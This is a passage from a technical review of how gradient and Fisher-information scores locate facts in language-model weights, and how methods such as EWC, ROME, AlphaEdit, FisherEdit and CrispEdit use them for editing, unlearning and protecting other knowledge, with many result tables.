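| Share of the text | Top 5% of weights | Top 1% | Top 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.29 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that 1% to 5% of the text is enough. That seems fair for general-purpose scores, but 1% of WikiText-103 is still about a million words. The scores are also least stable for the top 0.25% of weights, and methods that edit a tiny share of the network choose from these weights. Even with 1% of the text, the correlation for them varied widely between layers, with a standard deviation of 0.48.

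When the aim is to score a single fact, sampling error comes from the wording of the prompt. The gradient for one prompt and one answer is exact, but Chen and colleagues found that paraphrases often lead to different neurons. Using a dozen paraphrases might reduce this error, but five hundred unrelated sentences wouldn't.

### Reusing an optimiser's squared gradients

Adam, the optimiser used to train many language models, already keeps a running average of squared gradients for every weight. Li and colleagues tested whether this average could replace a separate Fisher calculation. This average differs from the empirical Fisher in two main ways. Adam averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them, so opposing gradients from different examples cancel. It also averages over training steps, and its usual settings give substantial weight to roughly the last thousand, so some of the gradients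 come from earlier versions of the model.

Squaring the gradient after averaging it over examples gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher information, up to a known scale factor, if the answers are sampled from the model. Gradients for such answers have a mean of zero, so the products of gradients from different examples average to zero. With answers taken from the dataset, these products need not average to zero and the estimate is biased, though the bias differs from that of the ordinary empirical Fisher.

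Li and colleagues found that Adam's running average of squared gradients did about as well as the empirical Fisher across six tests, which included merging models, pruning them and protecting old skills during new training. Adam's average was slightly worse for pruning and better for one way of merging. Computing the Fisher took between 2.5 seconds and about 14 hours, depending on the test, while loading Adam's average took less than a second.

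Scale needs care, however. The penalty that elastic weight consolidation adds to the loss for new training is

(λ/2) Σⱼ Fⱼⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ,old)²,

where λ sets the overall strength. On a series of image-recognition tasks, accuracy was 76.0% with the empirical Fisher and 75.3% with a rescaled version of Adam's average, but only 61.5% when Li and colleagues used the average without rescaling it or adjusting λ.

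Adam's average reflects whatever text the model saw late in training, so it can't be used to identify which weights matter for a particular fact, such as one about the Eiffel Tower. It could indicate which weights the model needs for text in general, for comparison with those that matter for the fact. But developers seldom release these averages with a model, so outsiders would usually have to compute the scores themselves.

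### Is a wrong score still a useful ranking?

A method that selects the top 0.1% of weights only needs scores in roughly the right order. For a single prompt in the one-logit model, the empirical Fisher for weight j is (1 − p)²cⱼ² and the true Fisher is p(1 − p)cⱼ². They differ by a factor that is the same for every weight, so they rank the weights identically. With a full vocabulary, the two are no longer exactly proportional, because different wrong answers depend on different weights. Even so, substituting one for the other should do less harm to a ranking of weights for one fact than to a comparison between facts.

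Averaging over prompts can change how weights rank. Suppose one weight affects only a fact to which the model assigns probability 0.99, and another affects only a fact to which it assigns probability 0.01, each at the same rate. Their true Fisher scores are equal, but the second weight's empirical Fisher score is much higher. Rescaling a layer can also change the ranking, unless the weights being compared are all in the same matrix.

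Practical tests give the defence some support. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, trained a small image classifier on five tasks in turn and protected the earlier ones with elastic weight consolidation. He tuned λ separately for each way of computing the Fisher:

| Fisher computed from | Final accuracy, % | Training time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
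| All possible answers, all examples | 84.9 | 972 |
| All possible answers, 500 examples | 84.6 | 668 |
| One answer drawn from the model, all examples | 83.8 | 817 |
| Given answers, all examples | 83.3 | 817 |
| Given answers, squared after adding up each batch | 83.4 | 667 |
| No protection | 69.5 | 627 |

The exact Fisher beat the empirical one by 1.6 points, about a tenth of what either gained over no protection. The first two rows also support van de Ven's advice to use fewer examples before resorting to a cruder formula when computing time is short. But tuning λ can hide an error that scales every score by the same factor. On an easier set of tasks, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version, so a setting copied from another paper could fail completely.

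Sharma and colleagues tested the ranking more directly by perturbing BERT's weights and plotting the loss. Perturbing the top-scoring 0.25% affected the loss about as much as perturbing the top 40%, while perturbing randomly chosen weights produced no consistent pattern. The high-scoring weights therefore did have an unusually large influence on the loss. However, the scores came from general text, where a weight can rank highly because the model needs it for almost every sentence.

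## Do the weights picked out actually hold the fact?

A weight can strongly influence an answer without storing the fact behind it, so a high gradient or Fisher score needs to be confirmed by other tests. If a set of weights holds the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, changing those weights should remove that fact and leave facts about the Louvre intact. Changing the same number of other weights should be much less effective. The fact should also stay gone after a little training on something else. If it returns, it was probably still stored somewhere in the model. Most studies check something easier, such as whether two methods pick the same site or whether an edit there works.

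### Agreement between methods

When Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, they compared it with integrated gradients on several example facts in GPT-2 XL. The gradient maps were scattered and did not highlight the last token of the subject or the middle MLPs, both of which causal tracing had identified.

Park and Jo found a much closer match in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. They took the vector m that an MLP outputs at one token and computed

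score = Σₕ mₕ ∂log p/∂mₕ,

where p is the probability of the correct object. To a first approximation, this is how much log p would fall if the MLP's output were zero. They averaged the absolute scores over facts and then combined them over windows of ten layers. The rank correlation between these scores and causal tracing was 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. Actually setting the MLP outputs to zero, ten layers at a time, agreed with tracing about as closely (0.95 and 0.98).

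The two comparisons differ in enough ways to explain the conflict. Meng and colleagues looked at single facts and single layers, and plotted a norm, in which positive and negative entries can't cancel. Park and Jo's averaging removed much of the noise but also made agreement easier. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, so both curves are smooth, and two smooth curves that fall towards the later layers will have a high rank correlation even if they differ in detail.

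The methods also agree only on a region that different facts share. Park and Jo split each model's facts into three groups by the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and tracing peaked in the same place for all three. That region may be where the model looks up subjects in general. Knowing it doesn't help someone editing the model tell the weights for the Eiffel Tower from the weights for the Louvre.

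Related methods can share a mistake, too. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) point out that replacing a component's output can do damage in two ways. It deletes information the model needs, but it can also "spoof" later layers by making them treat the prompt as a different one, or as something unlike anything in training. Only the deletion measures the component's importance. Their remedy, optimal ablation, uses the constant that does the least damage on average over a task:

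a* = argminₐ E[ L(M(x; a), M(x)) ],

where M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference. They tried this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the median component, the optimal constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero. When researchers silence neurons or MLPs by setting them to zero, much of the effect they measure may therefore be spoofing.

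Li and Janson report that optimal ablation also identifies the components involved in factual recall better than earlier methods. However, it can't locate one fact from one prompt. With a single prompt, the best constant is the value the component already has, so ablation does no damage and every component looks unimportant. The method needs a varied set of prompts, and it then locates the components that matter for the whole set.

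### What a successful edit can establish

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best where tracing finds the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J already knew and used ROME to install a false answer at each of nine layers, including the last. For every fact and layer, they compared the edit's success with the share of the lost probability that tracing recovered there. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. They then used regressions to see how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained:

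| Predictors | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The last layer probably accounts for much of the 0.947. ROME is at a disadvantage there because it targets its change at the subject's last token, and no attention follows the last layer to carry that change to the end of the prompt, where the model answers.

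Other tests left more room for tracing to matter. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT and two versions of constrained fine-tuning, and with four other goals: erasing the right answer, making it more probable, installing whatever answer the model gives when noise hides the subject, and making the model give the right answer despite the noise. The last goal, called Fact Forcing, matches causal tracing in both its prompt and its target. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and adding the tracing effect never explained more than another 3.2 points. The clearest relationship came from Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

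The erasure result is the hardest to reconcile with localisation, because erasing a fact seems to require changing the weights that store it. But Hase and colleagues measured erasure by the probability of the old answer, and an edit can lower that probability without changing those weights.

An edit can change the model's answer without changing the weights that store the old fact, because each layer adds its output to the hidden state. Suppose those weights put the "Seattle" logit 6 points above the "Paris" logit. If an edit in another layer raises the "Paris" logit by 10, the model answers "Paris" by a margin of 4, even though the weights that store "Seattle" are unchanged. ROME searches for a layer output that yields the new answer, so it can succeed at any layer where a change can affect the answer. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that information builds up gradually over many layers,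 and that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute.

Better editing at one layer therefore suggests that the layer is a good place to change the answer, but the fact may be stored elsewhere. The same applies when layers chosen by Layer Gradient Analysis outperform randomly chosen ones. In Park and Jo's experiments, tracing and editing success ranked the layers almost identically in LLaDA (0.98) but not in Dream (0.33), where edits also worked well in later layers that tracing had ranked low.

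Comparing an edit at the chosen site with one at a random site helps only if both edits are good. Wang and Veitch (2025) show this for truthfulness rather than facts in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* An earlier method had chosen 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B by training classifiers on their activations, and steered each head with a vector computed from the same activations. With those vectors, the chosen heads did far better than random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, and the random heads often did just as well as the chosen ones. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, editing any one of five of them was enough.

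The original advantage may have come from the steering vectors, which could be noisy at heads where the classifiers did badly. The same doubt applies to Dai and colleagues' edit of knowledge neurons, which adds a fixed word vector. That edit never worked at random neurons, but one trained for those neurons might work.

### Facts and grammar

If high scores are signs of stored facts, they should look different when there is no fact to store. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammatical number in BERT, where the model has to choose "those horses" over "that horses". The paper tested 283 determiner-noun pairs, each in 1,000 sentences. The method picked out the same neuron for every pair with "these" or "those", and another neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with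 "that".

Grammar was about as easy to localise as facts. Niu and colleagues measured how similar the neuron scores were across prompts, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Similarity ranged from 0.55 to 0.67 for six sets of agreement sentences and from 0.26 to 0.68 for six factual relations. The neurons for both were mostly in the top layers.

Editing the neurons made "this" about four times as probable and cut the probability of "these" by more than half. Yet the model nearly always gave the grammatical form the higher probability, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. Silencing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can describe a singular noun but usually appears with plural ones, so the neuron wasn't purely grammatical.

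Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, which they don't regard as knowledge. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a model could localise both grammar and facts. But the experiment does weaken these scores as evidence for a stored fact, since the same procedure gives similar scores when no fact is involved. The small effect on the final choice also suggests that the rest of the network has enough information to make the choice without these neurons.

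They also found that ROME's edits were narrow. After ROME changed a person's field of work, such as from philosophy to linguistics, the model gave the new field in more than 99% of cases. When asked for the person's occupation, it gave the matching one ("linguist") in only 52% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 58% for LLaMA-2 7B. When ROME changed a country's capital, the model got the reversed statement right in 24% to 34% of cases. The reversal failures are weak evidence about where the fact is stored, because models store the two directions separately, but the occupation failures are harder to explain if ROME had rewritten the fact itself.

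### Finding planted text

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted text in weights they chose, because the location of memorised text is otherwise unknown. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they trained a fresh copy of the model to memorise it while changing only a random 1% or 0.1% of the MLP value vectors bⱼ. They then counted how many of the neurons whose vectors they had changed were found by each localisation method.

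All five methods did far better than chance. Picking 0.5% of the neurons at random would find about 0.5% of those holding the planted text. When Chang and colleagues planted the text in 0.1% of the neurons, the best method, Hard Concrete, found more than 80% of them in three of the four models. Hard Concrete learns a mask over all the neurons at once, and is trained to keep as few as possible while the model still reproduces the text. Integrated gradients found fewer, but did about as well as silencing each neuron in turn.

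This is a real success for a gradient method, but it may not carry over to methods that use weight gradients. Neuron j adds kⱼbⱼ to the layer's output, where kⱼ is its activation. If δ is the error at that output, then at a single token

∂L/∂kⱼ = δ·bⱼ, whereas ∂L/∂bⱼ = kⱼδ.

The gradient for the activation depends on bⱼ, which is where the planted text is. The gradient for the weights depends on the neuron's activation and the error, but not directly on what bⱼ contains. Two equally active neurons therefore get weight gradients of the same size, and the same total empirical Fisher, even if only one of them holds the text. Multiplying each weight by its gradient brings the content back in, because

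bⱼ·(∂L/∂bⱼ) = kⱼ(δ·bⱼ),

which is the neuron's activation times its gradient. A squared weight gradient, by contrast, measures how much the answer would respond to a change in the neuron's vector, whatever that vector holds now.

Planting may also make the task too easy. Chang and colleagues trained only the selected vectors, and kept going until the model had memorised the sentence almost perfectly, so those vectors may stand out more than they would after ordinary training. They therefore ran a second test on passages that models had memorised during their original training. For each passage, they silenced the neurons that a method picked and measured the change in the share of tokens the model reproduced correctly. These are the results for GPT-2 XL with 0.5% of the neurons silenced, in percentage points:

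| Neurons chosen by | Target passage | Other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 |
| Slimming (another learned mask) | −57.8 | −6.4 |
| Silencing each neuron in turn | −46.1 | −4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 |
| Size of activation | −29.5 | −4.7 |
| Random choice | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The random baseline makes this some of the best evidence that localisation finds something real. It is less clear which method is the most selective, because integrated gradients did the least damage to other passages partly by removing less of the target. It is fairer to compare the methods at roughly equal levels of forgetting. On that basis they were about equally selective in Pythia-6.9B, where silencing 0.1% of neurons with Hard Concrete lowered scores by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other passages, and silencing 0.5% with integrated gradients lowered them by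 32.3 and 4.9. In Pythia-2.8B, the same comparison favoured integrated gradients, which lowered scores by 30.3 and 2.1 points, compared with 29.0 and 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

No method found neurons that affected only one passage. Silencing the neurons that Hard Concrete picked out for one postal address also damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and the neurons picked out for poems, Shakespeare and the Bible overlapped. Chang and colleagues note that the method may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts.

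The memories were also spread over many layers. In GPT-2 XL, silencing 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers, about 300 in total, erased more of the target passage than silencing the same number in any single layer except layer 1. Silencing neurons in layer 1 also badly damaged other passages. If facts are spread out in the same way, editing one layer will usually leave much of the old memory in place.

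### Does knowing the location help with unlearning?

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used each of three localisation methods to choose 10% of the MLP value vectors, then trained only those vectors to make the model forget a tenth of the authors in TOFU. They did the same with a random 10%, a control that many earlier studies had lacked. One method scored vectors by activation, and the other two used gradients. MemFlex picks vectors whose gradients are large on the forget set and point in a different direction from those on the retain set. WAGLE multiplies weights by their gradients and subtracts a term for interference with the retain set.

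The table gives the logarithm of forget quality at the point where each model had lost 5% of its general ability. Zero is ideal.

| Vectors chosen by | LLaMA3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −20.37 | −21.10 |
| Random choice | −14.87 | −14.13 |
| Activation | −16.84 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | −15.97 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | −16.61 | −15.17 |

Random choice did best in both models, although every score was far from zero. MemFlex and WAGLE weren't designed for whole value vectors, which might have put them at a disadvantage. But when Lee and colleagues ran WAGLE on individual weights, as intended, it still scored worse than random choice (−13.54 against −11.40).

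To test whether these methods had picked the wrong vectors, Lee and colleagues controlled where the forget set was learned. They first fine-tuned a model on the retain set alone, then taught it the forget set by changing only a random 10% of the value vectors. They then made it unlearn the forget set by changing either those same vectors or an equally large random set with no overlap. They tried four unlearning losses on two models, with five runs each and two measures of success. There was no significant difference in any of the 16 comparisons, and every p-value was above 0.3.

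Five runs could be too few to detect a modest advantage. With one loss on LLaMA, for example, the true region scored −8.56 and the random region −9.45, but the standard deviations were 1.39 and 1.91. The second measure, which scores the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention from 0 to 1, was steadier, and the two regions differed by no more than 0.018 on average.

However, the planted vectors stayed unchanged when Lee and colleagues changed the random region. The model still had all the weight changes that had taught it the forget set, and the new changes only counteracted them. Both measures are based on the model's answers, so neither would reveal this.

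Boglioni and colleagues also scored each weight in their models with planted personal data by how much unlearning had changed it. They then calculated how often a weight where the data had been planted outscored one from elsewhere. Chance would give 0.5. For email addresses in the one-billion-parameter model, the best ordinary method, SimNPO, reached 0.515. An "oracle" that could change only the weights where the data had been planted reached 0.915.

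They then tried to recover the forgotten addresses by briefly training each model on other people's details and asking for the addresses again. The oracle leaked the fewest addresses, even though it used plain gradient difference as its loss.

SimNPO scored near chance partly because of how the test was set up. The gradient for weight Wᵢⱼ at one token is δᵢkⱼ, and Boglioni and colleagues scattered the planted weights at random within each matrix. A planted weight and its unplanted neighbour therefore have gradients of similar size, and a method that follows the gradient will change both. Ordinary training isn't restricted to randomly chosen weights and tends to change those with large gradients most, so gradients could be a better guide to naturally stored facts than this test suggests.

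### The case for localisation

The two planted-data studies can both be right. Changing weights almost anywhere in the network may be enough to suppress a fact, while removing it permanently requires changing the weights that hold it. If so, location matters little to someone who only wants the model to give a new answer, but a lot to someone who has to delete private data from a model that others can retrain.

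Some evidence from outside planted data supports this. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) located parameter vectors that encode hundreds of concrete concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* also argues that identifying the components behind a mechanism can make editing and unlearning more precise and effective.

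But the oracle experiment doesn't yet prove that choosing the right weights gave the protection. The oracle differed from SimNPO in its loss as well as its location, and it could change only about 15% of the eligible weights. Any small set of weights might have given some of the same protection. Boglioni and colleagues also found that the oracle resisted the attack no better than SimNPO for phone numbers and driver's licences. The experiment lacked a comparison with the same loss applied to a random mask of the same size. Lee and colleagues made that kind of comparison but didn't try to bring the forgotten facts back. Running the attack on their two regions would test the defence directly.

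The gradient methods need further controls of their own:

| Method | Comparison so far | Control still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient (Park and Jo) | Causal tracing and silencing | The same analysis on prompts with no fact to recall |
| Knowledge neurons | Random neurons, with the same fixed edit | An edit trained specially for the random neurons |
| Weights with the largest gradients (Stoehr and colleagues) | A random 0.1% of weights | An attempt to bring the paragraph back with brief training on other text |
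| Layer Gradient Analysis | Three random layers on one dataset | More random layers and more datasets |
| FiDAL | Fixed layers | Editing each fact at the matrix chosen for another fact |
| FILA and VILA | The usual random start for the adapter | The same adapter with importance scores shuffled between rows |

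## Can Fisher information predict what an update will damage?

An edit must not damage the model's other knowledge, even if the editor doesn't know where the old fact was stored. Fisher information seems better suited to predicting this damage than to finding facts, because it measures how much the model's answers change when its weights change. But the scores have to cover the knowledge at risk and stay accurate for weight changes as large as those in real edits.

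### Protecting a whole task

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017 for networks that learn several tasks in turn. Its penalty on changes to high-Fisher weights comes from Bayes' rule. Let A be the data for the old task and B the data for the new one. If the two are independent given the weights θ, then

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant.

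The term log p(B | θ) is the ordinary loss on the new task with its sign reversed. Everything the network should remember about the old task is therefore in p(θ | A), the posterior distribution over weights after training on A. That distribution is too complicated to write down, so EWC replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the old weights. With n old examples and a weak prior, the curvature at the peak is roughly n times the Fisher information. Keeping only the diagonal gives

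−log p(θ | A) ≈ (n/2) Σⱼ Fⱼⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ,old)² + constant.

EWC then replaces n with an adjustable strength λ, so the penalty is λ times the KL divergence that the diagonal Fisher predicts for the change.

This procedure does not locate individual facts, because each score is an average over the whole task. A weight can score highly because it matters slightly for every example or greatly for a few.

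Pang and colleagues trained language models on mathematics using LoRA adapters and compared EWC with two alternatives. L2-SP pulls every weight back towards its old value with equal strength. LS-LoRA, their own method, has no penalty and puts adapters in only some layers. Each cell below gives average accuracy on mathematics, then on commonsense questions, where the training might reduce accuracy.

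| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.6 / 33.4 | 55.0 / 59.1 | 54.3 / 32.0 | 38.1 / 64.4 |
| LoRA in every layer | 51.8 / 25.8 | 65.8 / 43.8 | 64.0 / 25.4 | 55.4 / 37.0 |
| LoRA with L2-SP | 46.2 / 29.8 | 65.2 / 52.5 | 63.6 / 28.9 | 55.0 / 41.5 |
| LoRA with EWC | 51.9 / 27.5 | 65.2 / 50.9 | 62.5 / 29.1 | 55.1 / 39.9 |
| LS-LoRA | 52.2 / 31.8 | 66.9 / 58.1 | 64.8 / 34.8 | 56.2 / 46.2 |

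Weighting the penalty by Fisher information added little here. EWC protected commonsense reasoning better than no penalty in all four models, but the equal penalty protected it even better in three of them. In two of those three, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, the two penalties gave practically the same mathematics scores.

LS-LoRA did best overall, although it uses no information about commonsense reasoning. It runs 100 mathematics examples through the model and selects the layers that most change the direction of the hidden state. These also tend to be the layers with the highest empirical Fisher for the new task. Across models and tasks, the rank correlation between a layer's input–output similarity and its empirical Fisher was between −0.76 and −0.91. The choice of layers mattered, since adapters in the same number of random layers in Llama-3.2-1B scored 51.4 on mathematics and only 27.1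 on commonsense questions. Choosing layers this way probably helped because a smaller change is enough where the new task's loss responds strongly. The scores therefore indicate where training will be effective, which may reduce damage even if they don't predict it.

### What AlphaEdit's projector contributes

Editors who install hundreds of facts one batch after another face a similar problem, because small amounts of damage add up. AlphaEdit tries to prevent this by removing from each update the directions that feature heavily in the keys a layer receives on ordinary text. It collects these keys as the columns of a matrix K₀ and finds the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ whose eigenvalues are above a threshold τ. It then multiplies the update by a projector P that removes those directions, so the update has little effect on the layer's output for ordinary keys. It also penalises the size of the update,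 with strength λ.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that most of the method's effect comes from the penalty, not the projector P. In Llama-3-8B, only a few dozen directions exceeded the default threshold, and P was almost the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Switching the projector off also made almost no difference to edit success, generalisation or locality over most of the range of λ. This is stronger evidence than the small number of directions, since a few dozen directions could carry much of the ordinary signal.

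At λ = 10⁻⁵, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and performance collapsed. At 10⁻⁴ they had large temporary spikes in size, and from 10⁻³ upwards they stayed bounded. Lowering τ made the projector remove more directions, which improved locality but sharply reduced edit success and generalisation, because those directions also carry part of the signal needed for the new facts.

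### FisherEdit's update

FisherEdit drops the projector and puts EWC's penalty into the least-squares problem that MEMIT and AlphaEdit solve. Let K₁ contain the keys of the new facts, E the changes they require in the layer's output, and Kₚ the keys of earlier edits. FisherEdit chooses the update Δ that minimises

‖ΔK₁ − E‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ Σᵢⱼ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ².

The term with Kₚ discourages changes to facts edited earlier. Because no term mixes different rows of Δ, each row has its own solution:

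δᵢ = eᵢK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + λDᵢ)⁻¹,

where eᵢ is the i-th row of E and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix of that row's Fisher scores. Inverting such a large matrix for every row would be slow, so Yang and colleagues use an algebraic identity (Woodbury's) that reduces each inversion to a system with one equation per edited fact.

The case of one new fact with key k and no earlier edits shows what the scores do. The solution becomes

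Δᵢⱼ = eᵢ(kⱼ/Fᵢⱼ) / (λ + Σₘ kₘ²/Fᵢₘ).

Each weight's change is proportional to its input and inversely proportional to its Fisher score. Suppose two weights feed the same output, both inputs are 1, the scores are 1 and 4, and the output has to rise by 1. With a very small λ, the weights change by 0.8 and 0.2. The Fisher-weighted sum of squared changes, ΣFΔ², is then 0.80, compared with 1.25 if both weights had changed by 0.5.

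ROME's update has the same form, with C in place of Dᵢ, so it accounts for interactions between inputs but not for differences between outputs. FisherEdit scores each weight separately but leaves out those interactions.

Yang and colleagues compute the scores once, before editing, from 1,000 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They use the empirical Fisher and score only the matrices they plan to edit, the second MLP matrix in layers 4 to 8. Computing the scores took 18 minutes, compared with almost 11 hours for AlphaEdit's preparation on 100,000 Wikipedia samples.

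### How much does the Fisher weighting add?

The main test applied about 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, with CounterFact's original, lenient scoring.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | FisherEdit | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 100.0 | 64.2 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FisherEdit | 99.9 | 71.1 | 66.7 |
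| Olmo-3-7B | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 75.8 | 72.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | FisherEdit | 99.4 | 79.5 | 73.3 |

Averaged over the three measures, FisherEdit led AlphaEdit by 1.1 points on Llama, 2.4 on Qwen and 1.4 on Olmo. Part of this lead came from AlphaEdit's default penalty being too strong. When Yang and colleagues tuned that penalty for each model, the lead shrank to 0.3, 1.9 and 1.0 points.

In Qwen and Olmo, FisherEdit mostly helped with paraphrases and left locality almost unchanged, although one would expect a penalty on damage to improve locality. In Llama, locality improved by 2.4 points in the main run, but when Yang and colleagues shuffled the edits and repeated the comparison three times, the two methods' locality scores averaged 73.9 and 73.8. Generalisation was 2.5 points higher with FisherEdit in those runs.

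To isolate the effect of the scores, Yang and colleagues replaced them all with ones. In Llama, locality fell from 75.7 to 72.2, while edit success and generalisation hardly changed. Replacing only the top 1% of scores with the layer's median lowered locality to 74.0, so the highest scores seem to matter. But they kept λ fixed when they replaced all the scores with ones, so they probably changed the penalty's overall strength as well as its pattern.

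With the same λ, AlphaEdit's objective differs from the all-ones version only in the projector. If the projector had almost no effect, the two should have had nearly the same locality, yet AlphaEdit scored 74.9. Either the projector has a larger effect at this setting than the earlier test suggested, or the two implementations differ in some other way.

The best evidence for FisherEdit comes from RippleEdits, a dataset that tests other facts about the edited subject. For example, after an edit changed Anthony Deakin's occupation from researcher to art dealer, the model should still know which university he attended. FisherEdit raised locality substantially, from 33.4 to 42.3 in Olmo and from 45.7 to 51.1 in Mistral-7B, while edit success and generalisation stayed within a point of AlphaEdit's. In Olmo, however, the edit's new answer still scored higher than the correct one in more than half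 of the locality tests.

### What does a fixed calibration set leave unprotected?

The penalty protects only what the calibration questions test. A random sample can easily miss the few questions for which a weight matters, which leaves that weight's score close to zero. Because FisherEdit divides by the score, it moves such a weight more than the others if the weight's input is active.

Empirical Fisher scores are also an imperfect guide to damage because they come mostly from questions the model gets wrong. The correct answers to which the model assigns the highest probability contribute least.

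FisherEdit worked almost as well with 50 questions as with 1,000, averaging 87.9 over the three measures compared with 88.7 in the same test. Fifty questions can't cover much of what a model knows, so the useful part of the scores probably reflects weights that the model needs for almost any text. Identifying those weights may be enough to keep the model fluent, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000 edits. But that small rise is little evidence that the model still knows obscure facts.

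Yang and colleagues also checked whether the scores go out of date. After 1,000 edits, the new scores had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 with the old ones, and updating the scores after every batch made the results slightly worse. But both sets of scores came from the same MMLU questions, so this doesn't test whether those questions were the right choice. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing calibration text to suit the ability that needs protection, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. This is a practical way to protect a known skill, but not every fact in the model.

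### Editing only in flat directions

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) imposes a hard constraint, whereas FisherEdit uses a penalty. It trains on the new facts with ordinary gradient descent but removes the part of each step that would most disturb the model's predictions on a sample of Wikipedia text, as measured with K-FAC.

Each pair of eigenvectors, one from K-FAC's input matrix and one from its error matrix, defines a direction in which the weights can change, and the product of their eigenvalues is the curvature in that direction. CrispEdit rotates the gradient into these directions, sets the entries with high curvature to zero, and rotates the result back. This avoids building the full projector, which would have one entry for every pair of weights.

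An ordinary second-order expansion of the loss requires the model to be at a minimum, where the first-order term vanishes, but large models usually stop training before they reach one. Ikram and colleagues avoid this problem by using a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the first-order term by definition. With the usual loss for next-word prediction, this divergence is exactly the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, so the curvature is again the Fisher matrix.

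They prove that exact null-space projection on a layer's inputs, the idea behind AlphaEdit, is more restrictive than their own condition. An update that leaves the layer's output unchanged for every calibration key can't change the predictions, but an update that changes the output in ways later layers ignore is also safe. Yet AlphaEdit's projector was found to remove very little. This is probably because the exact null space leaves too little room for new facts, so in practice AlphaEdit needs a threshold so loose that the projection barely restricts the update.

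Ikram and colleagues installed 3,000 ZSRE facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had another language model judge Llama's answers. The table also shows accuracy on grade-school math and on following instructions.

| Method | New answers, with a question-answering prompt | New answers, without it | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1 | 2.9 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
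| Fine-tuning one tuned layer | 69.5 | 25.2 | 75.5 | 70.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 76.0 | 67.9 |

CrispEdit taught the model the most facts and kept its general abilities nearly intact. Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer preserved those abilities just as well without any curvature information, but it taught the model fewer facts. CrispEdit's lead over AlphaEdit depended on the test. Without the question-answering prompt, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer more often than the one edited with CrispEdit on CounterFact (50.5 against 38.4) and on WikiBigEdit, a set of facts from Wikidata (73.9 against 28.4), though it lost much more general ability in both cases.

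CrispEdit preserved the benchmark scores with as few as 100 calibration samples. Those benchmarks cover reasoning, instruction following, mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge. They don't test recall of rare facts without answer options, which is the knowledge that an average over Wikipedia text is most likely to miss.

### Facts that depend on flat directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that models use low-curvature directions to recall facts. They computed K-FAC for OLMo-2 7B on about 20 million tokens, drawing the answers from the model itself. They then rewrote two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 in terms of K-FAC's directions. In each matrix, they kept the highest-curvature directions that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

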